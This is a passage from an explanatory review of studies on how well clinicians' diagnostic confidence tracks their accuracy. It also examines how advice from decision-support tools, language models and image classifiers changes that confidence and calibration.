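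Changes to a diagnosis may be less well chosen when researchers require everyone to reconsider. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, participants had to generate alternatives to their first diagnosis. They kept that diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they did change it, they were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. The residents who chose for themselves whether to reconsider made five times as many good changes as bad ones. Students know less than residents, so choice may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the idea that clinicians' own doubts are somewhat informative about whether a diagnosis is wrong.

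### Wanting information and using a tool

*Confidence and Information Access in Clinical Decision-Making* reanalysed data on resident doctors from a study that compared reading the abstracts of medical articles with reading the full text. It defined confidence by whether residents felt they needed more information, much as Friedman's group had done. The correlation between confidence and accuracy (phi) was 0.164. If residents were right half the time and confident half the time, this would mean they were right in about 58% of the cases where they felt confident and 42% of those where they didn't. Access to online literature also had a significant effect on accuracy, so it mattered whether residents chose to look something up.

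There is less evidence about when clinicians value a diagnostic program. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung's review of 77 studies, *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, includes a 1999 study by Berner and Maisiak of how useful physicians found QMR, an early diagnostic program for internal medicine. According to the review, physicians were less confident in decisions where they used the program's recommendations than in decisions where they did not. They may have used the recommendations when they already felt unsure, or the recommendations may have made them less sure. We can't tell which from this comparison alone.

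Findings on other kinds of help are also mixed. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests, but also research that linked higher confidence to more specialist referrals. A confident doctor may refer a patient because the diagnosis is clear and the patient needs specialist treatment, so a referral is not always a request for a second opinion.

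### Evidence that confidence separates right from wrong

In other experiments, clinicians were clearly more confident when they were right. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 117 internal medicine residents eight written cases. After finishing all eight, the residents reviewed each case history and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They were about 12 percentage points more confident when right than when wrong, a large difference relative to the variation among residents (0.89 standard deviations). They were also faster when right, averaging 115 seconds rather than 129.

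Yet Staal and colleagues conclude that the residents were poorly calibrated, because residents' average confidence and average accuracy were only weakly related, with one explaining 3% of the variation in the other. This comparison tests whether more confident residents are more accurate than their colleagues, not whether each resident is less confident when wrong. Suppose every resident is right in six cases out of ten and is 12 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but cautious residents average 45% confidence and bold ones 75%. Average confidence would not predict who is more accurate, though each resident could still use their own doubts to decide when to ask for help. Each resident's accuracy was also measured imprecisely, from only eight cases, which tends to weaken any such relationship.

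The residents' wish for help better supports the pessimistic conclusion. Their confidence was noticeably lower when they were wrong, but they wanted additional resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that Staal and colleagues could not reliably distinguish from chance.

Dermatologists seem to match their actions to their confidence better than trainees do. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of skin conditions to medical students, dermatology residents and qualified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% (chance level) to 100%, and then decided whether to do nothing, order tests, consult someone or start treatment.

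| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +14.8 points | +5.5 points | +6.3 points |
| Link between confidence and being right (gamma) | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Link between confidence and whether to act (gamma) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Gamma, in the second row, is a correlation calculated from every pair of one right and one wrong answer by the same person, leaving out pairs with tied confidence. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer did. A gamma of 0.35 therefore means that dermatologists were more confident in the right answer in about 68% of pairs. The figure is about 62% for residents and about 54% for students, and the students' result was not reliably better than chance.

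The dermatologists and residents were similarly overconfident, and the difference between them in the second row was not statistically significant. They differed clearly in the third row, where the dermatologists' choice between acting and doing nothing followed their confidence much more closely. This doesn't measure help-seeking directly, because acting could mean starting treatment as well as ordering a test or consulting someone. But it suggests that clinicians may need to learn not only to have doubts but also to use them when deciding whether to act. Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and in 12.1% of the answers to these, the participant missed the diagnosis and chose to do nothing.

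Confidence tracked accuracy less closely among the rheumatologists in *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*. They put the right diagnosis among their top three in 42% of 132 case assessments. Their average stated chance of being right was 61% when they succeeded and 55% when they did not. They were more confident when they succeeded, but a six-point gap would be hard to act on, and their confidence averaged above 50% even when they missed the diagnosis.

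### Why the studies disagree

Aiyer and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence is rarely well calibrated, whatever their experience. This is a broad judgement about a very mixed set of studies. Only 33 of the 77 studies in their review analysed calibration, some by more than one method. Thirteen compared average confidence with accuracy, 11 compared confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, and 13 used correlations, either across one clinician's cases or across clinicians. The review did not assess the studies' quality.

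Some of the disagreement arises because studies describe similar results differently. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) asked anaesthesiology residents 13 questions and whether they were confident in each answer. The questions tested knowledge rather than diagnosis, but the paper's detailed counts allow a comparison with Friedman's internists. The residents were right in 90.8% of the answers they were confident in and 63.3% of the others, and the paper concludes that confidence discriminated well. Kappa calculated from these counts is about 0.31, almost the same as the overall figure that Friedman and colleagues called mild.

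| | Internists, difficult cases | Anaesthesiology residents, knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 50% | 81% |
| Answers given without confidence | 60% | 36% |
| Wrong answers given without confidence, as a share of all wrong answers | 74% | 69% |
| Right answers given without confidence, as a share of all answers without confidence | 38% | 63% |
| Kappa | 0.285 | 0.31 |

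If both groups asked for help whenever they lacked confidence, each would seek help on roughly seven in ten of its errors. A larger share of the anaesthesiology residents' requests would be unnecessary, mainly because they made fewer errors.

Case difficulty has a large effect on overconfidence. A doctor who always reports 70% confidence is underconfident by 15 points on a set of cases they get right 85% of the time, and overconfident by 30 points on a set they get right 40% of the time. Real confidence does vary with difficulty, but often too little. In Meyer's experiment, internists were far more overconfident on the harder cases than on the easier ones. The anaesthesiology residents, who answered 81% of questions correctly, were underconfident by about 17 points. A researcher can therefore make the same clinicians look underconfident or overconfident by choosing different cases.

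Friedman's results seem to break this pattern, since his cases were hard and underconfidence was still more common than overconfidence. This is probably because the studies measured confidence differently. Doctors can think they're probably right and still want help, so a doctor could rate their confidence 6 or 7 out of 10 in Meyer's experiment and still count as underconfident in Friedman's.

The range of difficulty in a test also affects discrimination. Clinicians have more chance to show that they can tell easy cases from hard ones when a test includes both extremes. In the dermatology experiment, the share of correct answers ranged from 7% to 88% across the main photographs. The same doctors may seem to have less insight when all the cases are about equally hard, because they have only subtler clues to go on.

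The format of the answers may explain why medical students did best in one study and worst in another. Friedman's students had to come up with diagnoses for long, complicated cases, and a student who can think of nothing convincing knows to doubt their answer. Helm's students chose from three options, so they always had a plausible answer. They would also have got a third of the answers right by guessing, which lowers discrimination.

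Clinicians' confidence also responds to factors that have little to do with accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians became more confident when they received extra information of no diagnostic value, or when they received all the information at once instead of having to gather it. Busy shifts and interruptions lowered confidence, but these studies could not show whether accuracy also fell. Experienced clinicians seem better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, though experience does not consistently improve calibration overall.

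### What a pull system would miss

Even a weak correlation is of some use. Friedman's internists would have asked for help in 60 of every 100 cases. Their diagnosis was wrong in 37 of those 60 (62%), compared with 13 of the other 40 (33%). A random 60 cases would have included only about 30 errors. It makes sense for doctors to use their doubts when deciding whether to consult a tool, but it would not be safe to assume they don't need one when they have no doubts.

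When a doctor is wrong and doesn't ask for help, the patient keeps the wrong diagnosis and may get the wrong treatment. Internists were wrong and didn't ask for help in 13 of 100 cases, and residents in 15. Friedman considers these doctors the bigger concern because they may also be unreceptive to evidence against their view. If so, unrequested advice will correct only some of their errors.

Unneeded requests for help were more common, at 23 per 100 for internists. These requests take time, and Meyer and Singh warn that underconfident doctors may order unnecessary tests and referrals. Friedman says in Today's Hospitalist that help can do harm if it leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

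Unneeded requests for help do fairly little harm when the tool is accurate, but they can cancel much of the benefit of a poor one. Suppose the internists consult a tool in all 60 cases where they want help, and always adopt its answer. If the tool is right 82% of the time, whether or not the doctor is, it will correct about 30 of the 37 wrong diagnoses and spoil about 4 of the 23 right ones. If it is right only half the time, as might happen on cases this hard, it will correct about 18 and spoil about 12.

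Push support can address errors that doctors don't suspect, but it interrupts them more often. If a tool also appeared in the 40 cases where the internists felt no need for it, their diagnosis would already be right in 27 of them. Friedman wanted a balance between overwhelming doctors with advice and waiting for them to ask, and argued only that *always* waiting was a mistake. His results support that claim, but they don't show that unrequested advice improves diagnosis, because nobody in the experiment received any.

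A push system can reduce interruptions by appearing only when its diagnosis differs from the doctor's. It then relies on its own ability to detect errors instead of the doctor's doubts, but it will not appear when both have made the same mistake. Meyer and Singh suggest another form of push support, in which the electronic record automatically lists possible diagnoses while the doctor is still gathering information. The list would appear before the doctor had settled on a diagnosis, so it would not depend on the doctor recognising an error afterwards.

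All these calculations assume that doctors who say they would seek help do so, which is optimistic. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports that junior doctors treating children in the Isabel trial sought and read advice only about 2% of the time, whereas Friedman's residents said they would want help in about 63% of cases. Friedman's cases were chosen to be difficult and most of the children's were probably routine, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But doctors may also not use a tool for reasons that better calibration would not remove, such as its poor fit with their work or, as Meyer and Singh note, worry about looking incompetent in front of patients.

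## Experiments with case descriptions: confidence before and after advice

In *The Impact of an Online Evidence System on Confidence in Decision Making*, Westbrook, Gosling and Coiera (2005) asked 44 doctors and 31 clinical nurse consultants (senior specialist nurses) to answer a question about each of eight written scenarios, before and after searching a collection of online medical sources. This produced 600 scenario answers in all. The searches returned documents rather than a suggested diagnosis, and some questions concerned treatment, such as whether to use nicotine replacement after a heart attack. But the experiment is relevant to diagnostic tools because the researchers asked about confidence at both stages and compared right answers with wrong ones.

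### Confidence in the evidence

Before searching, 37% of the doctors' answers and 18% of the nurses' were right. Clinicians were confident or very confident in 56% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, so their confidence was somewhat informative. Doctors were more confident in their wrong answers than nurses were in theirs.

After searching, both groups were right half the time. The nurses had more errors to correct, but their net gain was also larger as a share of their initial errors, about 39% compared with about 21% for the doctors. The doctors' greater confidence in their wrong answers may be one reason, though the experiment did not test this.

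The researchers also asked the clinicians how confident they were in the evidence they had found. Those who ended with a right answer were more confident in their evidence than those who ended with a wrong one. But more than half of the clinicians who kept a wrong answer after searching were confident or very confident in the evidence. Clinicians who had no answer before searching were equally confident in the evidence whether they reached a right or a wrong answer.

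Clinicians seemed able to tell good evidence from bad mainly when they already knew something about the question. If so, those who most need a decision support tool are also the least able to notice when its advice has misled them.

However, confidence in the evidence can differ from confidence in the answer. A doctor may trust a well-run trial but doubt that it applies to the patient, or may find only weak evidence but remain sure of the answer because of experience. These ratings therefore can't show whether the clinicians were calibrated after their search.

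Some recent studies of AI advice use a similar rating. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents assessed synthetic breast-imaging cases and rated their confidence in the AI's estimate of risk. Their median rating was 4 when the estimate was concordant with the case and 2 when it was discordant. Although they had less confidence in the discordant estimates, their recommendations for managing the patient were right in only 67.3% of those cases, compared with 84.0% of the concordant ones.

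Lau and Coiera (2007), in *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, reanalysed 400 of the searches by Westbrook's clinicians, from the six scenarios with an identifiable correct answer. Of the 134 answers that were right before the search, 30 became wrong. Of the other 266, which included "don't know" answers, 146 became right, about five for each one that became wrong.

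Lau and Coiera also checked whether confident clinicians were more likely to keep their first answer.

| Confidence before searching | Answers | Kept after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident | 33 | 67% |
| Somewhat confident | 94 | 61% |
| Confident | 71 | 75% |
| Very confident | 36 | 83% |

The relationship is in the expected direction but weak, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Even clinicians who were not confident kept two-thirds of their answers. Some may have found no better answer or found support for their original one.

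The reanalysis also helps explain how prior knowledge protects people. Lau and Coiera classed a document as pointing to a wrong answer if it appeared more often in searches that ended in a wrong answer. Clinicians who were right at the start opened more of these documents than helpful ones (65% against 35%), yet 78% of the clinicians were still right at the end. The classification depends on clinicians' final answers rather than on a reading of the documents, so it is only a rough guide to which documents were misleading.

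### A suggested diagnosis in the referral letter

Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) tested advice given with the case in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. Medical interns in Rotterdam read six fictional letters, each referring a patient to the emergency department. Two letters gave only the main complaint, two added the correct diagnosis and two added a plausible wrong one, such as appendicitis for a twisted ovary. The interns gave the most likely diagnosis for each case and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The main analysis covered 39 interns.

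| | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Mean confidence (0 to 10) | 6.23 | 6.21 | 6.36 |
| Mean number of diagnoses considered | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |

The researchers had expected a suggestion to make the interns more confident, but it had no detectable effect on confidence or accuracy. The interns were more confident when they were right (6.51) than when they were wrong (6.00), and this gap did not differ detectably between the three kinds of letter. However, each intern had only two letters of each kind, so the experiment could have missed quite a large difference.

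The result is only partly reassuring. Wrong suggestions did not lower the interns' accuracy on average, so few interns can have been misled, and the experiment provides little evidence about the confidence of people who are. Results also varied oddly between cases. In the case of a patient with a skin infection in the leg, the interns got 11 of 15 answers right when the letter wrongly suggested a blood clot but only 4 of 13 when it suggested nothing, though groups this small can differ a lot by chance.

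The interns considered fewer diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. An intern who considers fewer alternatives is less likely to find the right one later, and researchers who measure only confidence would miss this change. Interns might also treat a computer's advice differently from these suggestions, which came from a general practitioner.

### Better decisions without more confidence

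In *Comparative Impact of Guidelines, Clinical Data, and Decision Support on Prescribing Decisions* (2004), Sintchenko, Coiera and colleagues asked 31 specialists in intensive care and infectious disease to choose antibiotics for eight simulated patients. Depending on the case, the specialists had no support or could open guidelines, laboratory reports, or laboratory reports with a decision support system. When they used the system and the reports, their agreement with an expert panel rose from 65% to 97%, but here too, none of the forms of support affected their confidence.

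These were prescribing decisions rather than diagnoses, and a decision that agreed with the experts could still be wrong. The specialists chose whether to open the system, and opened it in 37 of the 62 cases where they had the option, so those who opened it may have differed from those who did not.

Even so, the experiment shows why calibration can change even when confidence does not. If the specialists had been 65% confident throughout, they would have gone from well calibrated to underconfident by 32 points. If they had been 97% confident throughout, they would have gone from seriously overconfident to well calibrated with the system's help. The actual change in calibration depends on how confident they were at the start.

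### More confidence without better decisions

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. The study tested ADIS, software that marks passages in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism and suggests whether the child meets them. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer each one for an autism evaluation. They had the software's help for two of the children. The researchers deliberately included cases where the software's suggestion was wrong.

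Mean confidence, on a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .058), although Leroy and colleagues call it significant in their discussion. The calculation seems to treat the 84 decisions as independent, even though each clinician made four. Clinicians were right in 24 of 42 decisions with the software (57%) and 28 of 42 without it (67%), a difference chance could easily produce. If both differences were real, calibration would have shifted towards overconfidence, but the study is too small to establish either.

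Most of the rise in confidence came from the trainees, whose scores went from 0.70 to 1.15. The scores of clinicians who had completed their training barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.50. The trainees had more room to gain confidence, and the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

Clinicians' accuracy with the software was 62.5% when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when the suggestion was wrong. Their confidence was about the same, at 1.31 and 1.40 respectively. Leroy and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' certainty no longer matched their performance.

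The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they group confidence by whether the software was right, not by whether the clinician was. After a wrong suggestion, clinicians still made the right decision in 4 of 10 cases. Fully trained clinicians made all four of these decisions, and they had good reason to be confident if they had recognised the software's mistake. The figure of 1.40 combines their confidence with that of clinicians who accepted the wrong suggestion.

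The trainees made four decisions after a wrong suggestion, and all four were wrong. Their average confidence rating for these wrong decisions was 1.25, slightly higher than the 1.12 they gave after right suggestions. Four decisions are too few to support a general claim, but a larger study should look for the same pattern.

### Language models and kidney disease

Larger trials have since tested language models. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, who completed 556 evaluations of complex written cases. According to the trial's registration on TrialX, participants gave up to three diagnoses for each case and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Those in the AI group then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their diagnoses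 once.

Participants' three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases in the group helped by GPT-5 and 37.2% in the control group. Median confidence was 7 with GPT-5's help and 6 without it. The article's main results give each group's overall confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

In the AI group, the middle half of the confidence ratings ran from 6 to 9, so at most a quarter were below 6. But 42.5% of the answers were wrong. Even if every rating below 6 belonged to a wrong answer, at least 17.5% of all answers were both wrong and rated 6 or higher. That is about two in five of the wrong answers, and the true share could be much larger.

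By the same calculation, at least 13% of all answers in the control group were confident errors. Both figures are lower limits, so comparing them can't show whether GPT-5 increased the number of confident errors. GPT-5 did make low confidence less common. In the control group, a quarter of the ratings were 3 or below.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 178 cases that participants had initially got wrong, and participants corrected 85 of them (48%) when they revised their answers. In the other 93, they saw the right diagnosis but did not adopt it. These cases made up roughly four-fifths of the errors that remained in the AI group.

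Bentegeac and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to take up correct suggestions, and propose better interfaces and training in the use of AI. The most useful result the trial could provide is how confident participants were in their own diagnoses when they did not take up a correct suggestion. If they were sure, overconfidence may have kept them from using good advice. If they were unsure, they may not have recognised the right answer when they saw it, which better calibration would not fix.

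The article reports that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers in the AI group, because the published percentages imply a total of about 68. GPT-5 was probably right in many of those cases too, which would make the figure overstate participants' resistance to bad advice. Trials that focus on wrong advice, such as the one by Chanda and colleagues, count only the cases where the model was wrong.

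In about 22 cases, both the participant's first answer and GPT-5's suggestions were wrong. Any false confirmations are among these cases, but the group medians cannot show how confidence changed in them.

### When confidence and accuracy rise together

In the nephrology trial, accuracy rose by about 20 points and median confidence rose by one point out of ten. Calibration could have improved, stayed the same or worsened, depending on participants' initial accuracy and confidence and how the increases were distributed.

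The effect of advice on the average gap between confidence and accuracy depends partly on the gap beforehand. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in a group that was 60% confident before advice, and so overconfident by 20 points. If confidence rises to 70%, the gap shrinks to 10 points. At 80% it stays at 20, and at 90% it grows to 30. A group that was well calibrated before advice, with confidence at 40%, would need a 20-point rise in confidence to stay well calibrated.

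The same mean confidence can result from very different ratings of right and wrong answers. The table shows three ways mean confidence could rise from 60% to 70% in this example.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 40% | 72% | 52% | 60% |
| After advice, first possibility | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
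| After advice, second possibility | 60% | 78% | 58% | 70% |
| After advice, third possibility | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

All three possibilities halve the group's overconfidence, from 20 points to 10. But discrimination rises from 20 points to 25 in the first, stays at 20 in the second and falls to zero in the third. The third could happen if doctors stopped using their own judgment of each case and were as confident in every diagnosis as they were in the tool.

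Discrimination can fall after advice even if a doctor's judgement is no worse, because the errors that advice removes may be the ones the doctor already doubted. Suppose a doctor is unsure of five wrong diagnoses and sure of five other wrong ones, and a tool corrects only the first five. The doctor's average confidence in the remaining errors will be higher than the average across all ten, even if their confidence in each remaining error has not changed. To distinguish this effect from worse judgement, researchers need each clinician's confidence ratings on the same case before and after advice, not just group averages.

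### Students and rheumatology

One trial did check whether confidence still tracked accuracy after advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes how 68 students diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use any resource except a language model, and nearly all used Google. The other half first did the same, then entered the case into ChatGPT-4o and answered again. The model gave five possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation.

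The students with ChatGPT chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and the control group did so in 32.4%. The mean confidence of the students with ChatGPT rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1 in the control group. The researchers divided confidence by ten to compare it with accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 32% | 61% | +28 points |
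| ChatGPT group, before using it | about 46% | 52% | +6 points |
| ChatGPT group, after using it | 78% | 70% | −7 points |

The students who used ChatGPT were much better calibrated than the control group. They went from slightly overconfident in their first answers to slightly underconfident after using ChatGPT, but the size of the gap between their confidence and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers call the shift towards underconfidence a kind of "mis-skilling", which seems harsh for a gap of 7 points on a scale that wasn't designed to report probabilities.

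The loss of discrimination is more worrying. In the control group, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by about 2.4. In the ChatGPT group, the figure was about 1.6 before the students used the model and 1.03 afterwards, so their confidence was no longer useful for predicting whether they were right. This resembles the third possibility in the example above, in which average calibration improves but discrimination disappears.

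The difference from the control group is statistically clear. The change within the ChatGPT group is less certain, because the before-and-after analysis puts the later figure between roughly 0.5 and 2.0, a range that includes the earlier figure. By then the students were giving few wrong answers, which makes it harder to measure how their confidence differed between right and wrong answers.

A single case probably had a large influence. It described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. About 74% of the students in the ChatGPT group diagnosed it correctly before they consulted the model, but only 53% did afterwards. ChatGPT was right about this case only 18% of the time, and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. The number of students who chose that diagnosis rose from 1 to 13, and those 13 answers were more than half of the group's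 23 wrong answers across all three cases.

If those 13 students trusted ChatGPT's answer in this case as much as in the cases where it was right, that alone could have removed much of the link between confidence and accuracy. A trial with many cases would show whether this happens generally or only when a model makes a convincing error. Two students who had first chosen rheumatoid arthritis asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their original diagnosis.

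### First answers when help is coming

Both trials of language models compare answers before and after advice, but the answers before advice may not be typical of clinicians working alone. Participants in the AI groups could expect to see suggestions and get a second try, so they may have put less effort into their first answer or felt less committed to it.

The first answers differed from those of the control groups. In the nephrology trial, the AI group included the right diagnosis among its three answers in 25.4% of cases before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, compared with 37.2% for the controls. In the rheumatology trial, the ChatGPT group began nearly a point less confident than the controls, although its first answers were more accurate. Less effort on the first answers could explain the nephrology results but not the rheumatology results, and some of the difference in each trial may be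 due to chance.

The apparent benefit of advice depends on the comparison used. In the nephrology trial, the AI group's accuracy rose by 32 points after advice, but it finished only 20 points above the controls'. The students' confidence rose by 1.8 points after advice, but it finished only 0.9 points above the controls'. The comparison between groups is the better guide to the tool's effect because it doesn't depend on first answers that people gave while expecting help.

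Before any students used ChatGPT, the two groups had done the same task with the same resources, yet their overconfidence differed by 22 points. The change after using ChatGPT was only 13 points. With three cases and 34 students in each group, differences of this size can arise without any advice.

RheumNow reports on a 2026 trial in which Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, an AI system for diagnostic support, with physicians. The physicians' confidence exceeded their accuracy in every setting the researchers evaluated, and rose further after they used the system. They often relied on the AI too much and seldom too little, and the researchers concluded that such support "may increase confidence more readily than correctness". The students with ChatGPT, by contrast, ended up slightly underconfident because their accuracy rose more than their confidence. A tool that corrects fewer errors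 would not justify the same rise in confidence.

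## Experiments with medical images: confidence after agreement and disagreement

Experiments with images can show how confidence responds to advice more clearly than most experiments with written cases, because the question often has only two possible answers. When there are only two, a clinician and a tool that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer. The trials of language models mostly reported how confidence changed across a whole group, but one experiment with images reported the change for each combination of right and wrong answers.

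### Dermatologists and a melanoma classifier

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), 12 dermatologists from nine German university hospitals classified magnified images of skin lesions. Each saw a separate set of 100 images, half melanomas and half harmless moles, for a total of 1,200. For each image, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, which the paper reports as a percentage.

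The dermatologists later saw the same images alongside their own earlier answers and the diagnoses of a neural network, a program trained on thousands of labelled images. The screen also showed the network's confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers had told the dermatologists that the network was right about 80% of the time.

On these images, the network was right 81.9% of the time. The dermatologists were right 65.0% of the time on their own and 73.6% with the network's help. Their average confidence rose only from 65.0% to 66.8%, because they became more confident when the network agreed with their first answer and less confident when it disagreed.

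| First answers | Share of cases | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All agreements** | 63% | 67.0% | 79.1% |
| Both right | 55% | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 62.3% | 69.8% |
| **All disagreements** | 37% | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| Only the dermatologist right | 10% | 63.2% | 47.9% |
| Only the network right | 27% | 60.8% | 46.0% |

These are averages of the 12 dermatologists' own averages, so the smaller groups do not combine exactly into the larger ones.

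The third row shows false confirmation. The dermatologists became 7.5 points more confident in these shared errors, and ended up slightly more confident in them than they had been in their correct diagnoses before advice (67.3%). There were only about seven such images per dermatologist, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

When the dermatologist was right and the network was wrong, confidence fell by 15.3 points. Some of this fall occurred in the 39% of these cases where the dermatologists gave up their correct answer and then rated their confidence in the wrong one. Doubt was reasonable from their point of view, because they knew they were disagreeing with a fairly accurate tool and couldn't tell that it was wrong.

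Although the researchers had no group that looked at the images a second time without the network, repetition alone could hardly explain these results. A second look might make dermatologists more confident in every answer, but it would not make them much more confident when the network agreed with them and much less confident when it disagreed.

### How much confidence was justified

When the network agreed with them, the dermatologists were right about 87% of the time (55 of every 63 agreements). The earlier Bayes' rule calculation, which used this experiment's accuracies and assumed independent errors, gave 89%. The dermatologists and the network were both wrong in 8% of cases, compared with the predicted 6%. They may tend to err on some of the same cases, but the experiment is too small to rule out chance.

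At face value, the dermatologists reacted too little to agreement from the network. Their confidence rose to 79%, when 87% would have been justified. After disagreement, they either kept their answer or switched to the network's. Their final answers were right about half the time, and their average confidence in those answers was 44%.

But that last figure can't be a probability of being right, because with only two possible answers, someone who thinks their answer has a 44% chance of being right should choose the other one. The dermatologists' scale ran from "very uncertain" to "very certain", and some may have used 0 to mean a pure guess, which would be right half the time. If we treat the scale as running from 50% to 100%, we reach a different conclusion from the same ratings.

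| | Accuracy | Confidence if 0 means 0% | Confidence if 0 means 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 65% | 65% | 83% |
| After advice, all cases | 74% | 67% | 83% |
| After agreement | 87% | 79% | 90% |
| After disagreement | about 50% | 44% | 72% |

Under the first conversion, the dermatologists' average confidence equalled their accuracy before advice, and they were underconfident by 7 points afterwards. Under the second, they were overconfident by about 18 points before advice and 10 points after it, and most of the remaining overconfidence came from disagreements. We can't tell which conversion is closer to what the dermatologists meant. Under both, the network's advice raised their accuracy more than their confidence.

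### A wider gap between right and wrong answers

The results for discrimination are less sensitive to the conversion. Before advice, the dermatologists' average confidence was 67.3% when they were right and 60.8% when they were wrong, a gap of 6.5 points. After advice, it was 71.8% and 52.3%, a gap of 19.5 points, so their confidence distinguished correct diagnoses from incorrect ones much better.

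Most of this improvement probably came from agreement itself. If the dermatologists had used no other clue, and had simply reported 79.1% confidence whenever the network agreed with them and 44.3% whenever it disagreed, the gap would have been about 15 points, because far more of the agreed diagnoses were right.

The network's own confidence averaged 74.5% when it and the dermatologist agreed on the right diagnosis but only 35.8% when they agreed on a wrong one, so a dermatologist who looked at the figure had some warning of a false confirmation. This may partly explain why dermatologists' confidence rose less when both were wrong (7.5 points) than when both were right (12.4 points), though it still rose in both cases.

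After a disagreement, by contrast, the dermatologists' confidence barely depended on which answer was right. It was 47.9% when their first answer was right and 46.0% when the network's was.

The network therefore improved discrimination overall but made the dermatologists more confident in the errors it shared with them. About 26 of every 100 final diagnoses were wrong, and about eight of these were false confirmations. If the dermatologists had asked a colleague about every diagnosis they held with less than 60% confidence, they would probably have asked about most of the disagreements. They would have been much less likely to ask about the false confirmations, where their confidence averaged 70%.

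### Wrong advice without a fall in confidence

Two other experiments used a fictitious AI so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), Micocci, Borsci and colleagues gave 50 general practitioners pictures and short histories of ten skin lesions. The doctors diagnosed each lesion and rated their confidence on a five-point scale, then did both again after seeing the supposed AI's diagnosis.

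| | Number of lesions | Accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, everyday lesions | 5 | 73.6% to 86.8% | +12.7 points |
| Right advice, uncertain lesions | 3 | 37.5% to 54% | +1.5 points |
| Wrong advice | 2 | 46% to 22% | +5.7 points |

Only the first change in confidence was statistically significant, so the 5.7-point rise is not good evidence that wrong advice makes doctors more confident. The rise comes from about a hundred answers about two lesions, one benign and one malignant, and could reflect chance or something specific to either image.

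The experiment is better evidence that wrong advice can harm calibration. Accuracy fell by 24 points, so average confidence would have had to fall by about as much to keep the gap between them the same. Micocci and colleagues found no sign that confidence fell. But the result rests on two lesions, which the researchers chose to represent dangerous situations, so it doesn't show how often wrong advice has this effect.

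When the tool's advice was correct, accuracy rose by a similar amount on everyday and uncertain lesions, but confidence rose clearly only on the everyday ones. Doctors can evidently accept a tool's diagnosis of a difficult lesion without feeling much surer of it.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a larger experiment, in which 259 participants judged whether each of 21 images showed a normal eardrum, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. The supposed AI gave wrong advice on three images. On the 18 images with correct advice, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% and mean confidence from 4.0 to 4.3 out of 6. On the three with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, while mean confidence stayed at 3.2.

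Wrong advice shifted participants towards overconfidence by the full 16 points that accuracy fell, because mean confidence did not change. This holds however the confidence ratings are converted into percentages. Experience gave only limited protection. Among physicians with at least 11 years of clinical work, accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36%, while confidence went from 3.3 to 3.2.

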